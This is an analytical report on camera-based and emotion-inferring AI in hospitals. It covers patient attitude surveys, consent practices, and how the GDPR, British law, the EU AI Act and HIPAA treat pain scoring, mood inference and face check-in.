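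In *Surveillance is not 'safety'*, Sophina Mariette writes that as a patient under Oxevision she felt "unsafe, uncared for, scared and alone". This is one account, published by NSUN, a charity that campaigns against the system, but it describes harm that safety figures would not capture, because a ward could report fewer incidents while some of its patients felt abandoned. NSUN also says that independent research shows these technologies undermining trust and safety. Griffiths and colleagues found mixed views among patients and no consistent effect on safety in either direction, which does not support so strong a claim.

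*Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (Gooding, 2026) reports a workshop held in Australia in December 2021 with 16 people, including three who had used mental health services. Australian psychiatric wards did not widely use algorithmic video monitoring, so the participants were predicting its effects. The managers and the people who sold the technology mostly talked about safety, while the service users worried about privacy and trust. One service user said there was "no electronic monitoring that will tell you that my hope was just crushed". Better safety figures would not persuade everybody, because some participants thought privacy and dignity should not be traded against safety at all.

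One manager in the workshop said that staff in general intensive care monitor patients' bodies without hesitation, and implied that psychiatric patients deserved equally good monitoring. Cameras differ from heart monitors because they film the patient, and unease about them is not confined to psychiatric patients. *Citizens' perceptions of the ethics of telepalliative care* reports that when members of the public were asked about using cameras for remote palliative care in intensive care units, people in 10 of the 12 focus groups raised the feeling of being observed. Some thought that not knowing whether a camera was on would stop families and patients from talking freely in the last days of life.

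### Surveys about reading emotions

Patients who are uneasy about a camera in their room may still trust the hospital and tell their nurse everything. Those who lose trust may stop confiding in the nurse but still return when they next break a bone, because they have nowhere else to go. Surveys mostly measure unease rather than loss of trust, and they usually ask about situations respondents have never been in.

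For *A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology* (2021), Katsanis, Claes and colleagues questioned 4,048 American adults in November and December 2020. Respondents judged eight uses of facial recognition in healthcare and research, and a majority accepted six of them. The exceptions were scientists linking different sources of data for health research, which 46.5 per cent accepted, and healthcare providers monitoring patients' emotions or symptoms, which 48.4 per cent did.

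Not all of the remaining 51.6 per cent objected, because people could also answer that they were unsure. The question also combined emotions with symptoms, so someone who would welcome a pain scan but not a mood score had to give one answer for both. The survey measured opinion early in the pandemic, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and cannot show what Americans think today.

Katsanis and colleagues reported in 2020 that about seven in ten respondents were worried about their privacy if health researchers used video of their faces, but only 47 per cent were worried about data derived from facial images. This complicates the argument that an inferred label is more sensitive than the picture it came from. Respondents may not have realised how much software can derive from a face, or they may care more about who can see them.

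For *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed two groups between October 2021 and February 2022: 300 adults chosen to resemble the US population, and 385 who were people of colour, had experienced mental illness, or were transgender or non-binary. Participants imagined a computer program detecting their emotions from records of their daily activities and devices. They rated their comfort from 0 to 100 for each of 14 purposes, once for a program that used their face and once for one that used their speech or writing. The scenarios assumed that they had consented and that the healthcare provider would keep the information confidential.

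Roemmich and Andalibi describe the judgments as generally unfavourable. The average comfort rating for healthcare was about 50 in both samples, the middle of the scale, compared with about 33 for the workplace. Individual ratings varied widely. The paper also gives lower predicted scores for healthcare, mostly between 20 and 35, but their baseline appears to be someone with no trust at all in how healthcare providers handle sensitive information. The averages are a better guide to participants' answers, and they suggest that the public is divided. On average, participants were not comfortable even with consent and confidentiality, though the survey had no version without consent for comparison.

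The paper's introduction says that participants judged speech and text more negatively than facial emotion recognition, but its results show the opposite. In healthcare, participants rated their comfort with speech and text 4.1 points higher than with facial recognition in the representative sample, and 5.4 points higher in the other sample. The wording in the introduction must be a slip, since the paper later interprets the result as discomfort with facial recognition. The difference is real but small, and a hospital would not remove most of the unease by switching from cameras to microphones.

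The purpose made a similar difference to people's comfort. They were least comfortable with using data about their emotions to develop a therapy chatbot, which scored about 8 points lower than giving providers general insight into patients' wellbeing. Only early diagnosis of conditions such as dementia scored clearly higher than general insight, by 2 to 3 points. Detecting a risk of self-harm, the strongest argument for emotion recognition, scored no higher than general insight.

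Trust mattered more than either. People who rated their trust in healthcare providers 20 points higher were typically about 9 to 11 points more comfortable. Katsanis and colleagues also found that people who trusted clinicians with facial images were more comfortable with a study that used them. Both results suggest that people accept the technology more readily where they already trust the hospital, but they don't show what happens to that trust after the hospital starts using it.

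*Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* (Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2022 survey of 500 American adults, 43 per cent of whom had a history of mental illness. Those with such a history were more often uncomfortable with AI diagnosing depression and more worried about a wrong diagnosis. People who rated their own mental health as poor or fair were also more likely to say they would trust a professional less if the professional disagreed with the AI. The study compared many groups on many questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the last one suggests that patients may believe the software over a clinician who is right, a risk that critics of emotion software seldom mention.

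### How patients want to be asked

Hospitals have recently begun using AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Surveys about these systems show how patients want hospitals to ask for consent, but not whether people would accept a bedroom camera, because the systems do not watch patients or infer their emotions.

Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller questioned 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (2026). Of the 54 who answered the questions about consent, 24 wanted staff to ask every time they used the AI, 12 wanted to be asked at every visit, 6 were happy to agree once for all future visits, and 12 preferred that the clinic not use it at all. So two thirds wanted to be asked for consent more than once, whereas a clause in the admission papers would get it only once.

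Half of the participants wanted staff to tell them when the AI was in use, but 13 did not mind and another 13 would rather not know. A clinic can respect these preferences by keeping the explanation short and offering more to anyone who asks. A doctor's recommendation would have made 19 people more likely to agree and six less likely. Asked what would make patients more comfortable, 23 people chose assurances about data protection and only 10 chose a clear consent process. People seem to want both a choice and assurance that the hospital will look after the recording once they have agreed.

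In the much larger American survey, *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025) emailed patients of UC Davis Health in California in early 2024, before it introduced the software, and 1,893 responded in full. Forty-eight per cent expected the software to improve their visits, 33 per cent were neutral and 19 per cent expected it to make them worse. Forty-three per cent wanted to hear about the software when booking, and 32 per cent on arrival in the examination room. Patients most often preferred to be told in a conversation.

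Only about one in five people invited to take the survey replied, and they were older and more often white than the clinics' patients overall. The survey also told them that a doctor would check the notes and that the clinic would tell them about the device, so people who would object to being recorded without notice had no reason to say so. Still, respondents' preference for being told early makes sense for cameras too. A patient who learns about a bedroom camera before a planned admission can think about it at home with her family instead of deciding at the hospital.

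### Evidence of lost trust and avoided care

The studies offer a lot of evidence that some people are uncomfortable with monitoring, some evidence that it damages trust, and almost none about whether it makes people avoid care. In the fracture clinic, 16 of the 54 patients said they would be less open about their concerns if AI were listening, while 24 disagreed. The 16 were only predicting their own behaviour, but their answer is worrying because a patient who leaves out an embarrassing symptom in effect avoids part of her care.

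The best-documented harm from not asking patients for consent is the added anxiety the ombudsman found in the case of Miss B. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens, especially because the patients most upset by a camera are the most likely to complain.

Whether cameras make patients avoid care is hard to study on psychiatric wards because many of the patients cannot leave. They might refuse a voluntary admission the next time they are ill, or hide their symptoms from a community nurse so that they are not sent back. None of the ward studies followed patients after discharge. Opponents who say that cameras drive patients away may be right, but both they and the hospitals that deny it are relying on plausible guesses for now.

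### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares patients who were asked for consent with patients who were not. The closest is a study by Ndebele and colleagues, which Griffiths and colleagues include in their review. Staff sought consent to Oxevision from each patient, or from a suitable person such as a carer if the patient lacked capacity, and left the system off for anyone who did not agree. The consent rate was 67 per cent on a women's ward and 76 per cent on a men's ward. At North Staffordshire, only one of the 25 patients who had capacity and gave an answer refused. The difference may be due to how staff asked or how the trusts counted patients.

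Even with perfect records, comparing patients who agreed to the camera with those who refused would not show whether asking first changes outcomes. Patients who refuse may be more frightened, more suspicious of staff or more determined to harm themselves, so any difference in outcomes could come from the patients rather than the camera. The fair comparison is between wards where staff ask first and wards where the camera runs by default, with every patient on each ward included.

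A rough calculation can estimate how much less safe patients might be if they were asked for consent. It uses Buckley and colleagues' starting rate of self-harm and the corrected 22 per cent reduction, and assumes a ward where a third of patients do not consent.

- No cameras: about 49 incidents a year
- Cameras in every bedroom: 49 × 0.78, or about 38
- Cameras only for the two thirds who agree: (38 × ⅔) + (49 × ⅓), or about 42

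On these figures, asking patients for consent would lead to about four more incidents a year on a 16-bed ward than running every camera. The number would be higher if the patients who refused were at greater risk, and lower if staff checked on them more often in person. It would be close to zero if the cameras did not reduce self-harm. Researchers would need to follow about 50 wards in each group for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference this small. In practice they would need more, because a single patient can account for many incidents.

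Researchers in England would now find it hard to randomly assign wards to run cameras without asking patients, since NHS England wants staff to seek consent from those who have capacity. But trusts have been changing their policies at different times. Essex and RDaSH, for example, now leave each camera off until the patient agrees. Researchers could compare each trust's records before and after its change with those of trusts that had not yet changed, to help separate the effect of asking from any national trend. Where hospitals still differ on whether cameras for preventing falls need consent, researchers might be able to run a randomised trial of the two approaches.

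Researchers would have to measure trust and avoided care directly, as well as incidents. Someone from outside the ward could ask patients, in their first week and again a month after discharge, whether they had known about the camera, felt able to refuse it, and kept anything from staff because of it. Patients would answer more candidly after discharge, because staff would no longer decide when they could go home. Hospital records would show who missed follow-up appointments and who came back voluntarily in their next crisis.

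## What European and British law requires

Whether Joan's hospital is in Leeds or Lisbon, a version of the GDPR governs the data that software takes from her face. The Lisbon hospital must also follow the EU's AI Act, which regulates the software itself. Britain has no equivalent, so in Leeds older rules on confidentiality and mental capacity matter more. Neither place has a general rule that staff must ask a patient before software analyses her face. Joan's rights depend on whether the software checks who she is, scores her pain or infers her mood.

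### When data from a face are biometric

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. Article 9 restricts the use of health data, biometric data used to identify people, and a few other special categories of data.

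The template that confirms Joan's identity at the front desk meets this definition, so Article 9 protects it. The pain app measures her face, but not to identify her, so its measurements are not biometric data under the GDPR. Measurements from a camera that labels a patient's mood without identifying her are not biometric data either.

The results still get strong protection, because the GDPR treats anything that reveals a person's physical or mental health as health data. "Moderate pain" beside Joan's name is health data whether it came from a camera, a nurse or Joan herself.

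Mood is harder to classify. "Low mood, 81%" on a chart reveals something about a patient's mental health, but "bored" may not. Horiuchi (2026), a researcher at Rikkyo University, points out in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that the GDPR has no category for inferences about the mind, so protection depends on what each inference reveals. This gap matters less in a hospital, because the GDPR's recitals count information that staff collect while providing care as health data. If a hospital labelled moods to predict which patients would complain, it would be less clear that the labels were health data or that the hospital had a right to hold them.

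### Why hospitals can process health data without explicit consent

Explicit consent is only one of ten grounds on which Article 9 permits the use of special-category data. Hospitals mostly rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers processing necessary for medical diagnosis, health or social care, or the management of health services. The processing must have a basis in law or in a contract with a health professional, and someone with a duty of professional secrecy must carry it out or take responsibility for it. Raposo explains that the hospital also needs a ground under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. Public hospitals can usually rely on their public task.

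Hospitals have good reasons not to depend on consent here. A patient can withdraw explicit consent at any time, and a hospital with no other legal ground for keeping her records could then lose the note of her penicillin allergy. Asking for consent would also be misleading if the hospital meant to go ahead even if she refused. Raposo quotes the ICO, which calls this "inherently unfair".

Joan's pain score fits Article 9(2)(h) easily, because staff use it to treat her. Mood inference is more doubtful because the processing has to be "necessary". The software must be a proportionate way to help her, though not necessarily the only one, and the hospital has to consider whether something less intrusive would work as well. The speech model that did little better than guessing at a second German hospital would probably fail this test, because a short questionnaire is more accurate and the patient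 controls what she writes on it. Poor accuracy can therefore make an emotion tool unlawful even though the GDPR does not mention emotion recognition.

Face check-in is the hardest use to justify under Article 9(2)(h). Running a front desk is part of managing a health service, but a receptionist can find a patient's record from a name and date of birth. A hospital will therefore usually need explicit consent, which is valid only if the patient can refuse without losing anything, for example by showing a card instead. An unconscious patient cannot consent, but Article 9(2)(c) allows a hospital to process the patient's data to protect their vital interests.

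A hospital cannot rely on consent for facial recognition cameras above an entrance. Raposo notes that explicit consent requires an affirmative act, so walking past a sign is not enough, and that a second entrance without cameras would defeat the purpose of controlling who comes in. Many organisations justify security cameras on the ground of "legitimate interests", but that ground in Article 6 has no counterpart in Article 9. A hospital that wants a watchlist therefore needs specific support in national law.

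The GDPR thus requires explicit consent most clearly at the front desk. Patients might want the clearest protection elsewhere, since the Americans surveyed by Katsanis and colleagues were more wary of emotion monitoring than of most other uses.

Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets each EU country set stricter conditions for biometric and health data, so the Lisbon hospital has to check Portuguese law too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for verifying identity when the person alone controls the biometric data, for instance on her own phone. This would make one kind of face check-in lawful without explicit consent. The proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's note *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

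A hospital that relies on Article 9(2)(h) must tell Joan what data it collects, why, on what legal ground and for how long. It must also assess the risks before it uses sensitive data on a large scale. If it relies on its public task, she can object, and the hospital must then show compelling reasons to continue. It normally may not let software alone make a decision that seriously affects her, such as whether she can go home.

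### Consent to care is a separate matter

The GDPR governs whether a hospital may hold and use a patient's pain score, while medical law and professional duties govern whether a nurse may examine the patient to obtain it. A manager who writes "consent not required" in a data protection assessment may be right about the data, but the nurse may still need the patient's consent for the examination.

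People can also mistake agreement to an examination for the legal ground for storing its result. When Joan nods at the nurse holding up the phone, she agrees to the examination, but her nod does not make consent the legal ground for storing the score. If she changes her mind the next day, the nurse must stop scanning her, but the hospital may keep the earlier score, just as the RDaSH trust keeps camera data already in a patient's record.

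### What British law adds

English law has long protected patients from unwanted touching, and a doctor who operates without consent may commit a battery. This protection does little for a patient who objects to a camera, because filming involves no physical contact. That patient has to rely more on confidentiality, human rights and mental capacity law, and on CQC and NHS England guidance on ward cameras.

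Under the common law duty of confidentiality, staff may share what they learn about Joan with others who are treating her, because she would expect it. Other uses generally need her explicit consent, a law that permits them, or a strong public interest. In 2017 the ICO found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving Google DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, had concluded that the trust could not rely on patients' implied consent, because it had shared the records to test software, not to treat those patients. By the same reasoning, Joan's implied consent would cover her nurse reading her pain score, but not the hospital sending a recording of her face to a supplier to improve its product.

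Public hospitals must also respect the right to private life under the Human Rights Act 1998. In *Bridges*, the leading British case on face recognition, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that police in South Wales had acted unlawfully in scanning crowds for people on a watchlist, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to list and where to use the cameras. The supplier, citing commercial secrecy, had refused to reveal enough for anyone to check the software for bias. The court called the refusal understandable, and Raposo reads the judgment as accepting the secrecy argument, but the court held that the police still had their own legal duty to look for discrimination. NHS hospitals have the same duty, so a hospital that cannot get test results for different ethnic groups has good reason not to buy the system.

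The Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies in England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legislation. Under the Act, a patient lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a patient may be unable to weigh the risks of an operation and still be able to refuse to have a camera watching them sleep.

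If Joan cannot decide, staff judging her best interests must consider her known wishes and whether the decision can wait until she recovers, consult people such as her daughter where practicable, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same end. If they then reasonably believe that she lacks capacity and that the scan is in her best interests, they are legally protected in carrying it out. They lose that protection if Joan has given her daughter a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare and the daughter, acting within it, refuses. Joan could also try to refuse scans in advance, since the Act's rules on advance refusals of treatment extend to diagnostic procedures.

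A best-interests decision, however, is not explicit consent under the GDPR. It can support a pain scan, for which the hospital can rely on Article 9(2)(h), but not face check-in, which usually needs explicit consent. When a confused patient arrives with nobody who has legal authority to consent for her, the receptionist should identify her by a wristband or by asking her relatives.

The ICO has been strict about face recognition where simpler methods exist. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because the company had not shown why it needed them when it could use identity cards. Later that year it reprimanded a school in Essex that had introduced face recognition in its canteen and assumed parents agreed unless they returned a form. The ICO said that failing to opt out was not valid consent. A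 hospital that enrolled every patient's face unless they objected would also lack valid consent.

The regulator has been even more sceptical about emotion analysis. In October 2022 it said it had yet to see any emotion AI that met the requirements of data protection law, and it warned organisations of the risk of discrimination. Its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics promised to set a high bar for systems that infer emotions from physical or behavioural characteristics. Neither statement bans the technology or deals specifically with hospitals, but an NHS trust that wanted to score patients' moods would face a regulator that doubts anyone has yet done so lawfully.

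### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

Under the AI Act, biometric data do not have to identify anyone. Article 3(34) covers data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification. Measurements of the corners of a patient's mouth can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The Commission accepts this difference in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, and says that each definition applies within its own law.

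Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. These data can come from a person's face, voice, heartbeat, gait or typing rhythm. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 on high-risk systems includes smartwatches that detect feelings while tracking heart rate.

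The European Union's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" from the definition of emotion recognition. It also excludes the mere detection of an expression, so software can record that a patient is smiling without counting as emotion recognition, but not conclude that she is happy. Recitals explain a law and are not binding in the way its articles are, and Article 3(39), which contains the definition, mentions neither pain nor fatigue. A court would probably still follow this recital, since it clarifies the article without contradicting it. That would settle, for EU legal purposes, whether pain counts as an emotion, which the usual medical definition of pain as a sensory and emotional experience leaves open.

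The boundary is less clear in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* warns that people can mistake expressions of pain or fatigue for emotions, and that the Commission does not distinguish between emotion and mood. The Commission wants "emotion" read broadly, and a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude", so "low mood" is probably covered. PainChek's checklist includes distress, but a carer fills in that item. A later version that used the camera to score distress would come much closer to emotion recognition.

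Depression is the hardest case to classify. The Commission's guidelines do not count identifying that someone is sick as emotion recognition, but they do count detecting depression in medicine, and they treat depression detection at work as prohibited. A hospital that used a voice test for depression would be wise to assume that the rules on emotion recognition apply.

### The ban at work and in education

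Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A patient is neither at work nor at school, so a hospital does not need the exception to read her emotions. The Commission says the ban does not cover care robots, voice monitors that analyse emergency calls, or doctors who use emotion recognition during an examination. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* describes the ban too broadly, as a ban on emotion recognition with an exception for healthcare.

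The ban does protect hospital staff, because they are at work. Raposo suggested in 2024 that analysing the emotions of doctors and nurses could help hospitals cope with burnout. Under the Commission's interpretation, employers may not do this, because the medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, not general monitoring of wellbeing. A harder case is Prégent's imagined surgeon, who is locked out of the system because software judged her not emotionally ready. Her hospital could invoke the safety exception, which covers protecting life and health. It would have to show that the monitoring was strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would protect patients, and it could not use the results to assess her performance.

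A camera used to detect patients' emotions will sometimes film a nurse as well. The Commission accepts that hospitals cannot avoid this completely, and it does not apply the ban on emotion recognition at work when the system is aimed at patients. The hospital must take steps to keep staff out of the analysis and make sure it does not harm them. Teaching hospitals have another reason to be careful, because the ban also protects students.

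A hospital that uses emotion recognition on patients could still break other prohibitions in the Act. For example, software might illegally exploit a vulnerability due to age or disability if it detected when a man with dementia felt lonely and used those moments to persuade him to buy something.

### The duty to tell patients

Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally in the EU has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The European Commission confirms the date, and White & Case notes that the 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems but not this one.

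The European Commission (2026) explained the duty in Article 50(3) in guidelines it adopted on 20 July. The hospital must inform Joan in a clear and distinguishable way, no later than her first exposure. The information must be accessible to people with disabilities, and its form can depend on how long the exposure lasts and on the hospital's relationship with the person exposed. Staff may use writing, icons, speech or a combination. A poster in the corridor might be enough for a visitor who passes a camera once, but it would be a poor way to inform a patient who cannot walk to it and will be monitored for days.

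The duty also applies when software analyses a recording later. A hospital that films patients for safety and then runs emotion software on the footage cannot rely on its original notice about cameras.

Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires the hospital to tell Joan only that the system is operating. She has to rely on data protection law to find out why. The notice does not give her a right to refuse, and the Commission stresses that it does not make the use lawful. A hospital can therefore comply with Article 50(3) and still lack a valid ground under Article 9 of the GDPR.

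Pain software does not trigger this notice as emotion recognition, but Article 50(3) also covers biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. It requires notice even for a system that only sorts visitors by age, and sorting patients into "mild" and "moderate" pain is arguably the same thing. The hospital has to tell Joan about the pain score under the GDPR anyway, so a sentence from the nurse would cover both duties.

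### The high-risk duties and their new dates

The AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it is not banned. Before selling such a system, the developer must manage its risks, use suitable training and test data, document how it works, build in logging and ways for people to oversee it, and make it appropriately accurate and secure. A hospital that uses it must follow the instructions, have a trained person oversee it and keep the logs. These duties do not include asking for the patient's consent, though they would push developers to fix some of the weaknesses in current emotion software, such as tests that exclude patients with dementia.

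An Austrian experiment illustrates what compliance might achieve. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the emotion recognition program behind an interactive film and assessed it with a checklist from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original data contained too little information on race and age to show whether the program worked equally well for everyone. The team found better data, improved the program and passed the two parts of the checklist it tried, reliability and fairness. It warned that this did not amount to legal compliance, because the European standards developers need for that were incomplete. The result also provides little evidence about how the program would perform on patients, since it was trained on labelled pictures of faces.

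The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but were delayed, mainly because the standards are missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's own list, which includes emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

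Medical devices remain in the part of the AI Act where products must meet its high-risk requirements directly. The Digital Omnibus moved only machinery to the other part, where the product's own safety law will set the AI requirements instead. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit device makers' duties because device law already gives equal or better protection. These limits may not reduce the overall level of protection.

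Software that monitors pain is likely to be high-risk under the AI Act. Raposo expects it to fall at least into class IIa under the EU's rules on medical devices, which means an outside body must check it before sale. The AI Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk, so from August 2028 a pain app would face much the same duties as a mood detector. A mood detector that is also a medical device goes through the device procedure, which covers both laws. Its maker would be prudent to work to the earlier date of December 2027, because the Act also lists emotion recognition separately as high-risk.

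If a developer has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a mood detector in 2029 that nobody had tested to the new standard. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems intended for public bodies must comply by August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems intended for private clinics.

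Face check-in mostly falls outside these duties. The Act lists *remote* biometric identification, which it defines as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance. At a kiosk, Joan looks into the camera on purpose and the software only confirms who she says she is. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a German law firm's summary of the draft guidance, puts identification with conscious participation outside the high-risk category. Raposo classed check-in cameras as high-risk in general, but that now looks right only for cameras that recognise patients as they walk in. Watchlists at the door would also be high-risk. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026) describes the guidance as a non-binding draft, with a final version due before the duties apply, so it could still change.

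The case of the unconscious man with no papers is hard to classify. He takes no active part when a nurse photographs him and searches the hospital's database, but the camera is at his bedside, not at a distance. If the final guidance treats this as remote identification, hospitals will have to meet the full set of duties for a use that could save his life and that few people would object to.

### Emotions that software infers from text

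Suppose Joan types messages to the hospital's app after she goes home, and software concludes from her words that she is depressed. This is not emotion recognition under the AI Act, because the software uses no biometric data. It would be emotion recognition if the software reached the same conclusion from the rhythm of her typing.

| What the software does | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? | Notice under Article 50(3) | High-risk duties |
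|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms Joan's face at a kiosk | No | No | None, under the draft guidance |
| Scores pain from her face | No | Unclear | August 2028, if a medical device of class IIa or above |
| Infers mood from her face, voice or typing rhythm | Yes | Since August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Infers mood from what she writes | No | No | August 2028, if a medical device of class IIa or above |

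Menne and colleagues' depression model used features of the voice, such as pitch and loudness, together with vocabulary, which a transcript preserves. A developer who analysed only the transcript could take a similar product out of the legal category while still giving the hospital a depression score, and the patient might not notice any difference.

The workplace ban has the same gap, although its wording does not obviously require one. Article 5(1)(f) refers to AI that infers emotions and does not mention biometric data. The Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use biometric data, for consistency with the rest of the Act, and gives analysis of written text as an example of what falls outside the ban. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

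Other rules cover part of the gap. The GDPR protects Joan's depression score as health data, whatever its source. Software sold to help diagnose patients is a medical device and will usually be high-risk for that reason. Since August 2026 developers have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, but Joan would learn only that she is writing to a machine, not that it is assessing her. The gap is widest for products that are not sold as medical, such as a dashboard that uses patients' messages to estimate how content they are.

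### Horiuchi's proposal to regulate the inference

Horiuchi proposes regulating the inference itself. The rules would apply whenever technology produces a label, score or alert that people treat as evidence of how an identifiable person thinks, feels or is psychologically disposed. They would apply whether or not the label was correct, and regardless of whether it came from a brain scan, a face or an email. They would not cover a nurse's own impression, or a heart-rate reading unless software turned it into a statement about anxiety.

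The idea draws on the 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Horiuchi cites paragraph 17, in which UNESCO asks countries to apply the same ethical principles to brain data and to any other data that allow inferences about mental states. In paragraphs 85 and 86 it asks them to consider treating all such data as sensitive, and to guard against companies requiring people to hand over these data to get goods or services. In paragraph 83 it favours stricter rules where the risk is greater. The recommendation is not binding and does not specify who would have to do what, which Horiuchi tries to do.

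The answers to seven questions determine whether a practice falls under one of three levels of duty or is prohibited unless someone can justify an exception. The questions include whether the person knows about the inference, whether it contributes to a major decision, whether the person can refuse without serious disadvantage, and whether age, illness or dependence on an institution makes them vulnerable.

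The level that applies to the depression score from Joan's messages depends on how the hospital uses it and whether she knows about it. If the hospital told her about the score and used it only to prompt a nurse to ring her, her age and illness would put it in the middle level. The hospital would need her explicit and renewable permission, which is more than Article 9(2)(h) demands, and would have to let her pause the analysis. If the score helped to decide whether she could go on living at home, it would probably move to the top level. The hospital would then need independent review, evidence that the tool worked for that decision, and a human reviewer free to reject the score. If nobody had told her, the same use would be presumptively prohibited, because it would combine secrecy, a sensitive attribute and a major decision. All three outcomes would be the same if the score came from her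 face.

Like Prégent, Horiuchi holds that even accurate inferences can do harm, for instance by making a person easier to manipulate. Horiuchi turns this into duties a regulator could check.

One objection to Horiuchi's proposal is that existing law is enough. This has some force in hospitals, where the GDPR already treats most of these labels as health data. Horiuchi replies that a hospital can follow privacy rules when collecting data and still use a worthless test. Another objection is that a legal category for "mental-state inference" would make weak science look respectable. Horiuchi therefore specifies that a label's coverage by the rules is not evidence that it is valid, and that a court or clinician may have to reject it. The thresholds are the weakest part of the proposal. By Horiuchi's account they are provisional, and nobody has tested whether regulators could apply them consistently.

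The proposal also leaves unclear whether pain counts as a mental state. Horiuchi excludes physiological variables that merely correlate with a mental state, but pain is something a person feels, and PainChek presents its score as evidence of it. If pain counted, every resident with dementia would be in at least the middle level because of their health and dependence on the home, and the home would need each resident's explicit permission or a specific legal reason to proceed without it. That would reopen the argument over whether a pain scan is ordinary care, an argument the AI Act's recital avoids by calling pain a physical state.

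## What United States law requires, and how China and Australia differ

If Joan had broken her hip in Chicago, her rights would depend much more on who ran the software than on what it read from her face. A federal health privacy law lets American hospitals use patients' information for care without asking them. Several states require consent before a company scans a face, but they mostly exempt hospitals' patient data. A Chicago hospital may therefore need a visitor's written permission to scan their face, but not Joan's.

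### What a hospital may do under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its Privacy Rule protect information that identifies a patient and relates to her health, her care or the bill for it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule, and its guidance on anonymising records lists 18 kinds of identifying detail, including full-face photographs "and any comparable images" and biometric identifiers such as voice prints. The rule does not cover a name or photograph with no link to health care. It does cover a patient's face template in a check-in system, because the template shows that she is a patient there, and it covers a pain score or mood label next to her name.

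The hospital can still use protected information without her authorisation for treatment, payment and health care operations, according to HHS's *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*, guidance last revised in 2003. "Operations" covers many administrative tasks, including staff training, fraud detection and customer service. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations*, contained the same rule in July 2026.

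All three of Joan's cases fit. The pain score is part of her treatment, as is a mood score that helps her doctor, and face check-in helps staff open the right record and bill the right insurer. Because customer service counts as an operation, a hospital could arguably use her mood to predict whether she will complain, a use that would be legally doubtful under the GDPR.

Joan gets a general notice of the hospital's privacy practices, which doesn't have to mention cameras or faces. She may ask the hospital not to analyse her face. The hospital may refuse, but it must follow any restriction it accepts. It must also limit access to records by role, so it cannot show a mood label to every employee. HIPAA gives her no right to sue. She can complain to HHS, which can fine the hospital, and a state attorney general can sue on residents' behalf.

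For most other purposes the hospital needs an authorisation, a signed form with required contents. A general consent form cannot replace it, so a vague clause in Joan's admission papers would not let the hospital sell footage of her to an advertiser. Most uses of psychotherapy notes also need an authorisation, but a mood score in Joan's chart would not qualify, because psychotherapy notes are a therapist's notes of a session, kept apart from the main record.

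HIPAA stops applying to patient data once a hospital has removed the listed identifiers and has no reason to think that what remains could identify anyone, or once an expert has determined that the risk of identification is very small. A hospital could remove the names and dates from pain scores and pass them to the software's maker without asking patients. Footage is harder to anonymise. *Audio and video monitoring of patients in the U.S., EU, and UK*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions blurring patients or reducing them to stick figures, and warns that patients may still need notice that a company is training AI on the recordings. Stick figures might be enough for software that detects falls, but software that detects pain from facial expressions needs the face, so a maker that wanted footage to improve such a product would generally need patients' authorisation or an expert's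 determination that the risk was very small.

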